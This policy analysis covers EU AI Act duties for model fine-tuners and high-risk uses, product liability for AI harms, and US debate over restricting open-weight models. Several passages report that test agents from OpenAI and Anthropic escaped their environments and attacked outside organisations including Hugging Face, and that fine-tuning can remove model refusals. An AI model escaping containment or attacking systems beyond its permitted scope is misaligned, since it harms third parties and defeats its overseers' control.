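Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one if the change significantly affects what the model can do or its systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes R1 on 100 million tokens of its own notes. It uses the same model, so it can simply compare the numbers of tokens:

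share of original training = 100 million ÷ 14.8 trillion ≈ 0.0007%

To reach a third of the computing power used in the original training, the hospital would need about five trillion tokens, far more text than any hospital has. If it did not know the original amount and could not estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk would be a third of 10²³ FLOP. The hospital would stay far below that limit too.

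The indicator helps ordinary users, but it can miss dangerous changes. Someone could undo a training-data filter for the small sum that Maiwald and colleagues estimated, publish the modified model, and fall far below the one-third mark. The Commission could still argue that the model's risk had changed significantly, since the mark is only indicative. The Commission also says it may revise its approach.

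A fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the law presumes the new one has it too, and the fine-tuner must assess and reduce that risk.

With a closed model, it may be less clear who made a modification. The customer supplies the examples, but the company that owns the model usually runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding whose modification it is.

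### Credit scoring, triage and medical devices

A hospital can be the provider of a *system*, the finished tool built around a model, even if it is not the provider of the *model* itself. The Act's strictest duties for such tools depend on their use. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging whether a person is creditworthy and sorting emergency patients by urgency. AI is also high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs approval from an outside body.

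According to the National Law Review, the EU postponed the duties for credit assessment from August 2026 to December 2027. A triage tool can be both an Annex III use and a medical device. The 2026 amendments require such a tool to follow the approval procedure for medical devices, but do not specify which of the two starting dates applies. The Commission published draft guidelines on what counts as high-risk in May, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

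The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, test its accuracy and have it assessed before use. Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, watch for problems, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

Before a bank first uses an AI system for credit scoring, it must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights. The bank must tell applicants that it uses the system, and a refused applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Public hospitals that use AI for triage must also assess its effect on fundamental rights.

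The 2026 amendments now allow banks and hospitals to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct serious bias if no other data will do. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. This permission does not require them to test for bias.

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses a general tool for a high-risk purpose. A bank that instructs a general chatbot to score loan applicants would take on the provider's duties, whether the model is open-weight or closed.

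Such a bank needs information from the model's developer. The amended Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information, access and help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This requirement seems hard to apply to a model that thousands of organisations download without contacting its developer. A bank that buys access to a closed model at least has a contract to which it can add the necessary terms.

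A high-risk system already on the market when these rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that left its local model unchanged could therefore remain exempt longer than one whose supplier kept redesigning the product, which creates a bad incentive to avoid updates.

### What the Commission can do

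Since August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

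The first formal investigations may concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both companies disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments during the summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations. The Commission has confirmed only that it sent both companies questions in October and is assessing their answers.

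The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reports that lawyers dispute how far the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly. The Chinese business outlet Yicai quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

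The Commission's powers are more effective for closed models, because an order to withdraw an open-weight model does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Developers cannot easily monitor these copies, and Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice therefore emphasises safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

National authorities will supervise most hospital and bank systems. The AI Office is responsible for systems whose developer also made the underlying model, except for medical devices and many systems supplied by financial institutions. By March 2026, more than seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point. A patient or borrower with a complaint may therefore find that the responsible authority is not ready.

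### The new product liability rules

Fines go to public budgets, not to people the model injured. Those people can seek compensation under Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which replaces a 1985 product liability law. EU countries must write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and the old rules still apply to products on the market by then.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but need not prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. A company therefore cannot avoid liability by arguing that its closed model is only an online service.

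The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. A borrower who pays too much interest because of a biased model would therefore have to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination. The Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on carelessness, but withdrew it in 2025.

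Claimants often cannot see how a product works, so the directive helps them in two ways. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Courts must also presume that a product was defective in any of these cases:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to provide.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
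- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If technical complexity still makes the case too hard to prove, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Volunteers who publish code are therefore exempt, and non-profits usually are too. The directive does cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data used for more than security or compatibility. If a company builds exempt code into a product and sells it, the company is liable for defects in that code.

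The law is less clear when a company such as DeepSeek gives away a model's weights and also sells hosted access to it. Under the AI Act, a developer can sell optional services without losing its exemption. Under the directive, a claimant could argue that the free release advertises the paid service and is therefore commercial. The developer would answer that nobody paid for the download. Courts will have to settle this, and they may also have to decide whether weights published without the training data count as open-source software.

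### One patient, two versions of the assistant

Suppose it is 2029 and all these rules apply. A woman arrives at a European hospital with a fever and confusion. The hospital's AI assistant rates her as non-urgent, and the nurse accepts the rating. She waits four hours with an untreated blood infection and suffers permanent kidney damage.

In the first version, the hospital bought the assistant from a medical software company, which built it on a closed model. The patient can sue the hospital under national medical law, but in many countries she would have to show that the hospital was careless, for example because the nurse overlooked obvious symptoms. The directive does not cover the treatment itself. The Court of Justice took the same position under the old law in 2011 in the *Dutrueux* case, after a faulty heated mattress burned a patient during surgery in France. It held that French law,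 not the EU's product rules, governed the hospital's liability.

She can also sue the software company as the manufacturer, without proving that it was careless. The model's developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. The developer would probably argue that its general-purpose model was not defective and that the software company should not have used it for triage, or should have tested it better. If both are liable, she can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

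In the second version, the hospital downloaded an open-weight model, fine-tuned it on past triage decisions and ran it on its own server. This strengthens her claim against the hospital, because the directive's definition of a manufacturer includes someone who makes a product for their own use. The Court of Justice reached a similar result under the old law in 2001. In *Veedfald*, a Danish hospital had ruined a donated kidney with a defective fluid made at another hospital under the same public authority, and the court held that product liability could apply even though nobody had sold the fluid.

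Her claim against the model's developer is weaker. She would first have to show that the free release was commercial. The developer could then argue that its model was sound until the hospital changed it. It may have no office in the EU, and no representative there either if the licence exempts it from appointing one. Suing a company in Hangzhou would be slow and expensive, and she might struggle to collect any compensation.

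Licences such as DeepSeek's offer no warranty. The patient can still sue, since a manufacturer cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person. But the lack of a warranty may prevent the hospital from recovering its costs, so it could end up paying for a defect that was already in the weights it downloaded.

The evidence is also in different hands:

| Evidence | Closed service | Hospital's own model |
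|---|---|---|
| Patient's record and the assistant's rating | Hospital | Hospital |
| Instructions given to the model | Software company | Hospital |
| Exact version of the model | Developer, if it kept it | Hospital, if it kept it |
| Examples used for fine-tuning, if any | Software company or developer | Hospital |
| Original training data | Developer | Developer |
| Similar mistakes at other hospitals | Perhaps the software company or developer | Perhaps nobody |

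With the closed service, evidence may disappear before the patient sues. She normally has three years from when she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but the hospital has to keep the system's logs for only six months. The developer may have deleted its records of her case after 30 days, or never stored them if the contract promised zero data retention. The developer may also have retired the model. A court can order a company to disclose only the evidence it has, so if the company deleted the records lawfully, the court may not presume a defect. The patient would then have to rely on the other presumptions.

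The hospital with its own model can rerun her case if it kept the weights, prompt and settings. An expert could run it 100 times on both the original and the fine-tuned model. If the original classified her as urgent 95 times and the fine-tuned model only 20 times, the fine-tuning would be the likely cause. If both usually classified her as non-urgent, the fault probably predates the fine-tuning. But the hospital is also the defendant, so the patient depends on it to have kept the right files and to hand them over, although a refusal would count against the hospital.

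Hospitals can close part of this gap. A hospital that buys a closed service can require the supplier to record which model version produced each rating and to keep those records for as long as patients can sue. A hospital that fine-tunes its own model can store a copy of every version it uses. Both should also record what the nurse saw and decided, because a court will also ask whether a person could have caught the mistake.

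### How American law differs

The United States has no national equivalent of the directive. Product liability is mainly state law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Claimants can usually demand a wide range of documents before trial, but most courts do not presume a defect just because a product is complex. American borrowers can challenge biased lending decisions under the fair-lending laws.

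In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the Character.AI app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother had sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. The judge also let the mother pursue Google as the maker of a component, because the complaint alleged that Google had helped integrate its language model into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury decided whether either company was liable.

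An open-weight developer might be harder to sue on this reasoning. Under a widely used American rule, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker substantially helped integrate it into a product and the integration made the product defective. A company that only posts weights online takes no part in building a hospital's triage assistant, so an injured patient would have to show that the weights were defective when the hospital downloaded them.

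## The American dispute over restricting open-weight releases

The United States has no counterpart to the EU's AI Act, and American developers can publish a model's weights without asking the government. Officials have considered limits several times. In 2024 the Commerce Department advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. In July 2026 the White House discussed sanctions and bans against Chinese companies that publish such models, but backed off within weeks.

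### The 2024 advice to monitor

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, published *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence about open-weight models so that it could act if the risks grew.

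The advice relied on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds. The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose that 2% of a certain kind of attack succeed when criminals have only a search engine, 5% when they also have the open-weight models already published, and 6% when they have a new one:

marginal risk compared with a search engine = 6% − 2% = 4 percentage points

marginal risk compared with existing models = 6% − 5% = 1 percentage point

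A regulator who blocked the new model would prevent only the last percentage point, and only until somebody else published an equally good model. A restriction can be judged the same way, by how much less harm would happen with it than without it.

NTIA acknowledged that numbers of this kind are extremely hard to get. It suggested watching for early signs of danger instead, including the abilities of leading closed models. Open-weight models would probably match those abilities "within months or years". Organisations that commented to NTIA disagreed about the delay. The Center for AI Policy estimated about 18 months, while Stability AI, which publishes open models, counted about eight months between GPT-3.5 and an open-weight rival, Llama 2. By late 2026 most public measures put the lag at three to seven months, so a government that waits for a dangerous closed model has less time to respond.

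The government was also slow to monitor Chinese models. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) counted only three published Commerce Department assessments of them by June 2026 and criticised delays of weeks or months. Remler is the former State Department official who wrote Just Security's article on Chinese models, and the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving paid for *Red Lines*. Remler wants the government to focus on absolute risk, because a model that can carry out a cyberattack by itself is a threat even if a better American one exists. Absolute risk is the better guide to how much a country should prepare, but whether blocking a particular release would help depends more on marginal risk.

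### The restrictions that Washington considered

Some officials had already tried to limit Chinese models in 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts, all of which ended when other officials objected that regulation would stifle innovation. Several of the officials who objected had left by July 2026, when the release of Kimi K3 revived the idea of limiting Chinese models.

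| Measure | Who considered it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Put Chinese AI developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them | Commerce Department | 2025 and July 2026 |
| Publish a warning about Chinese AI developers | National Security Agency and the national cyber director's office | 2025 |
| Make American hosts of Chinese models guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | White House | 2025 |
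| Use supply-chain rules against Chinese open models | Commerce Department | Summer 2025 |
| Impose sanctions, or ban American cloud companies from doing business with the developers | White House, Treasury and Commerce | July 2026 |

The immediate complaint in July was distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were possible. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) wrote that the administration seemed certain to add Chinese companies to the Entity List.

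On July 24 a group of technology companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". It had 235 signatories by early August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026), including Nvidia, Meta, Google, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. Anthropic declined to sign, according to Quartz (2026).

The administration then changed course. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a *New York Times* investigation based on accounts from more than half a dozen current and former government and industry officials. They said that after the outcry from Silicon Valley, the White House decided to focus on making American models more competitive.

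On August 4 officials showed companies a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models and explicitly does not restrict open models that are already out. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) describes the same decision more broadly, but the government still tested at least one open-weight model afterward, when CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September. Officials also said they might add open models to the framework later, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026).

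The exemption is odd because the framework offers pre-release review for closed models, which a provider can still repair or withdraw after release, but not for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. One explanation is that a voluntary process has little influence over Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". But that does not explain why American open-weight models are also exempt.

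Policy has changed only a little since then. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that a White House technology strategy published in August does not mention open weights, though the administration still has to produce a separate AI plan. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that by mid-October the government had not added any developer to the Entity List over distillation. Congress was considering narrower limits. The China FIREWALL Act would stop federal agencies from buying or using Chinese models, or software built on them. A section of the Senate's defence bill would do much the same for the Defense Department.

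On November 20 two House committees published a joint investigation, announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later cost billions of dollars. The main recommendations are to build an American alternative, find out where Chinese models are running, share information about threats, punish illicit distillation and work with allies. In early December American companies could still download and use Chinese models.

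### Huang, Amodei and their companies' interests

Jensen Huang of Nvidia became the best-known defender of open models. He told Axios, as quoted by Just Security, that "Open-source models that are excellent should be used." He wrote his first post on X on the day of the industry letter, and met President Trump, Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick soon afterwards.

In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) notes that Nvidia benefits if many organisations train and run models and none grows strong enough to design its own chips. Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American start-up that released its first open-weight model in October. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, admits that academics have an interest too, because open models are a "lifeline" for their research.

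Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the letter on July 27 in a post published by Anthropic. "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models," he wrote. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good", and argued that banning American businesses from using them would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chip-making equipment from China, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

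The first two would benefit Anthropic by slowing its Chinese competitors. The third would also bind Anthropic, but a large company can afford testing more easily than a small one. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) finds the company's security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

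Not everyone accepts Amodei's account. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies had brought the administration ideas for banning open models. The *New York Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals. The Axios source did not name Anthropic, and a company can seek restrictions on Chinese rivals without seeking a ban on open weights. The published evidence does not show what Anthropic said in private.

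### The case against release

The companies that signed the July letter agree with critics that weights are "beyond the original developer's control" after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their concession is more credible because most of them would benefit from fewer restrictions. They disagree with critics about how much harm open releases will cause.

The irreversibility of a release matters most if a model helps attackers faster than it helps defenders. Amodei gives the example of a future model that might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did not find this level of danger, so Amodei's argument is about later models. He presents the imbalance as a worry for testers to investigate.

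The evidence that safeguards fail is more immediate. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, and fine-tuning can remove refusals from models that refuse more often.

Unmonitored use is the hardest part to measure. Joshua Saxe, who used to test models' hacking abilities at Meta, expects military hackers to retrain open-weight models for their own operations. The models' developers would not see this use. Saxe told ChinaTalk that countries with weaker hacking programmes may gain more than the leading ones, because they could use a model instead of training people for a decade.

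But Saxe also thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers. Defenders have used it to fix tens of thousands of flaws, while attackers still mostly trick people or exploit known flaws. He wants an organisation that tracks how both sides use AI, because no part of the American government does so. NTIA recommended similar monitoring in 2024.

### The case for release

The best evidence that open-weight releases benefit research is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), a review by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The researchers searched papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models. They found 258 uses that required the weights, in 242 papers, and compared them with 137 papers that used closed models.

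They identified eight ways of using a model in research. Five were possible only with the weights:

- training the model further to expand its general knowledge
- compressing it
- combining it with other models
- modifying it in other ways
- measuring how it runs on different hardware

Fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings usually required the weights too, because closed services offer only limited versions of both. The eighth use, sending prompts and studying the answers, works with any model, and researchers did little else with closed ones.

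The review shows that weights make more kinds of research possible, but not how valuable the results were. It also offers little evidence about whether the most capable models should be open. GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, accounted for 49 of the 258 uses, and most of the models had between 7 and 70 billion weights. Researchers could do much of this work even if developers withheld their strongest models. People who study dangerous abilities are an exception. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says in Hall's *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that closed providers offer special access for defensive security research, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

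Access to the weights also helps outside auditors, as it did when CrowdStrike studied DeepSeek's refusals. Amodei doubts that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and attackers can also search the same weights for flaws. Openness helps most with faults such as bias, where a hospital or bank wants a fix and will install it.

The privacy and cost benefits of open-weight models are easier to demonstrate. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by an intruder. The analysis took hours instead of days, and no sensitive data left the company. The House committees' findings on cost are useful because the committees want Americans to use fewer Chinese models. They found that companies choose these models for their price, adaptability and near-leading performance, and that no American open-weight model competes at the price the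 market demands.

Supporters also argue that open models spread power. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, describes the leading closed developers as "already a duopoly" in revenue from AI models. Ion Stoica of the University of California, Berkeley, questions whether a few companies should hold the most powerful systems. A hospital that uses a model with published weights can change hosting companies without changing models, and hosting companies have to compete on price.

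Those who pay for training still have power. Artzi points out that volunteers can write open-source software mostly with their own time, but training a large model also takes expensive chips and electricity. Seven of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August were Chinese and open-weight. The House committees say that China is deliberately trying to make other countries dependent on its models, and that the developers have begun charging. A downloaded model limits that dependence because nobody can switch it off, but its users still rely on the developer for a better version.

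### Do closed weights contain the danger?

The test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models whose weights OpenAI had not released. Keeping weights closed prevents outsiders from copying a model, but it does not protect them from the developer's mistakes in testing it. Saxe says Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute had similar incidents within about a year, and that basic precautions such as better isolation and human monitoring would have prevented them.

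The signers of the July letter also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. The breach supports this claim, but it is a weak argument for publishing the weights of a model with the same abilities. OpenAI could correct its test environment and stop the agents. If the weights had been public, many people could have run such agents without common precautions, and no single company could have stopped them. The incident is a better argument for outside inspection of how developers test their models, whether or not they publish the weights.

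### What restrictions can do after publication

Several proposals fall between a ban and no action. Most work best before a developer publishes the weights. American law has little power over a Chinese developer, so each proposal also needs to be judged by what it can do after the weights are published.

| Measure | Before the weights are public | After a foreign developer publishes them |
|---|---|---|
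| Delayed release | Gives defenders time to fix flaws | Has no further effect on that model |
| Tiered access | Limits the full model to approved users | Can still give defenders stronger closed models |
| Release standards | Let a developer repair or withhold an unsafe model | Help buyers and hosts avoid it |
| Limits on hosting | Can deter hosts from planning to offer it | Remove it from American services, but not from private computers |
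| Controls on chips | Slow the training of the model | Slow its successor and make large-scale use harder |

A foreign developer may choose to delay a release, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3, but the US government could not have required Z.ai to wait. A delay by an American company helps only if its model is more capable than those people can already download, because attackers could otherwise use an existing model such as Kimi K3.

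Tiered access gives approved organisations a model before everyone else, or with fewer safeguards. It remains useful after a foreign developer releases an open-weight model, because defenders may need something stronger than the attackers' model. But defenders need approval before an emergency, or a closed model may refuse to help them, as happened to Hugging Face. The White House framework mentions "trusted partners", but in August companies did not know who would qualify.

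Release standards would set limits on faults that testers can measure, such as how easily an attacker can hijack an agent. A Just Security article proposes that NIST write them with American developers. NIST cannot make its standards binding, but large customers could demand compliance and the government could require it in contracts, as it did with NIST's rules for protecting sensitive information held by defence contractors. The article estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing. Remler also wants Chinese models assessed within 72 hours of release.

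Such tests would help a bank that doesn't want its agent to leak passwords. The bank's cloud provider may not have run them. Microsoft, for example, says in its documentation that it has not evaluated the models it does not sell directly, which include Chinese open-weight ones. But a criminal looking for a model that never refuses could use failed tests to choose one. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

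The Commerce Department could also bar American companies from hosting Chinese models. Just Security cites the department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky as a precedent. A hosting ban would reduce the number of American businesses exposed to a model's security flaws or political slant. It would do little against criminals who run models on their own hardware, and it could reduce monitoring, since some users would move from American hosts that keep logs to private servers or foreign hosts. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a model is released, but only if they are applied at the right points in the supply chain.

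The Entity List is a poor way to stop downloads because it restricts what American companies send to a listed developer. Z.ai was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and American companies had built its models into their programming tools.

Chips are a more promising point of control, because a company can't download them. Amodei argues that without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the United States, because it makes too few of its own. But companies can evade the controls. Kratsios has said that Moonshot got access to restricted chips directly and through data centres in Thailand. Chip controls also do little to stop criminals from using weights that are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

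Action against distillation would likewise affect only future models. Anthropic reported in October that new defences had cut by 90% to 99% the amount of Claude's reasoning that others could extract. It is uncertain how much this will slow Chinese developers. Dean Ball conceded that distillation could not explain away Kimi K3's performance, even though he works for OpenAI, whose models Chinese developers have an incentive to copy.

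Limits on government purchases are easier to enforce, but agencies would first have to know which models their software contains. The Senate's defence bill would also cover models fine-tuned or distilled from Chinese ones. A supplier may not know that a component comes from a Chinese model, and the House committees found that much of the use of Chinese models in the United States is hard to track.

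The Chinese government, unlike Washington, could stop a Chinese company from releasing a model. Uren cites reports that the government is considering export controls on new open-weight models, and doubts that it will tolerate the release of ever more capable hacking tools for long. Such controls would keep later models from criminals, but also from the hospitals and companies that rely on Chinese developers for updates.
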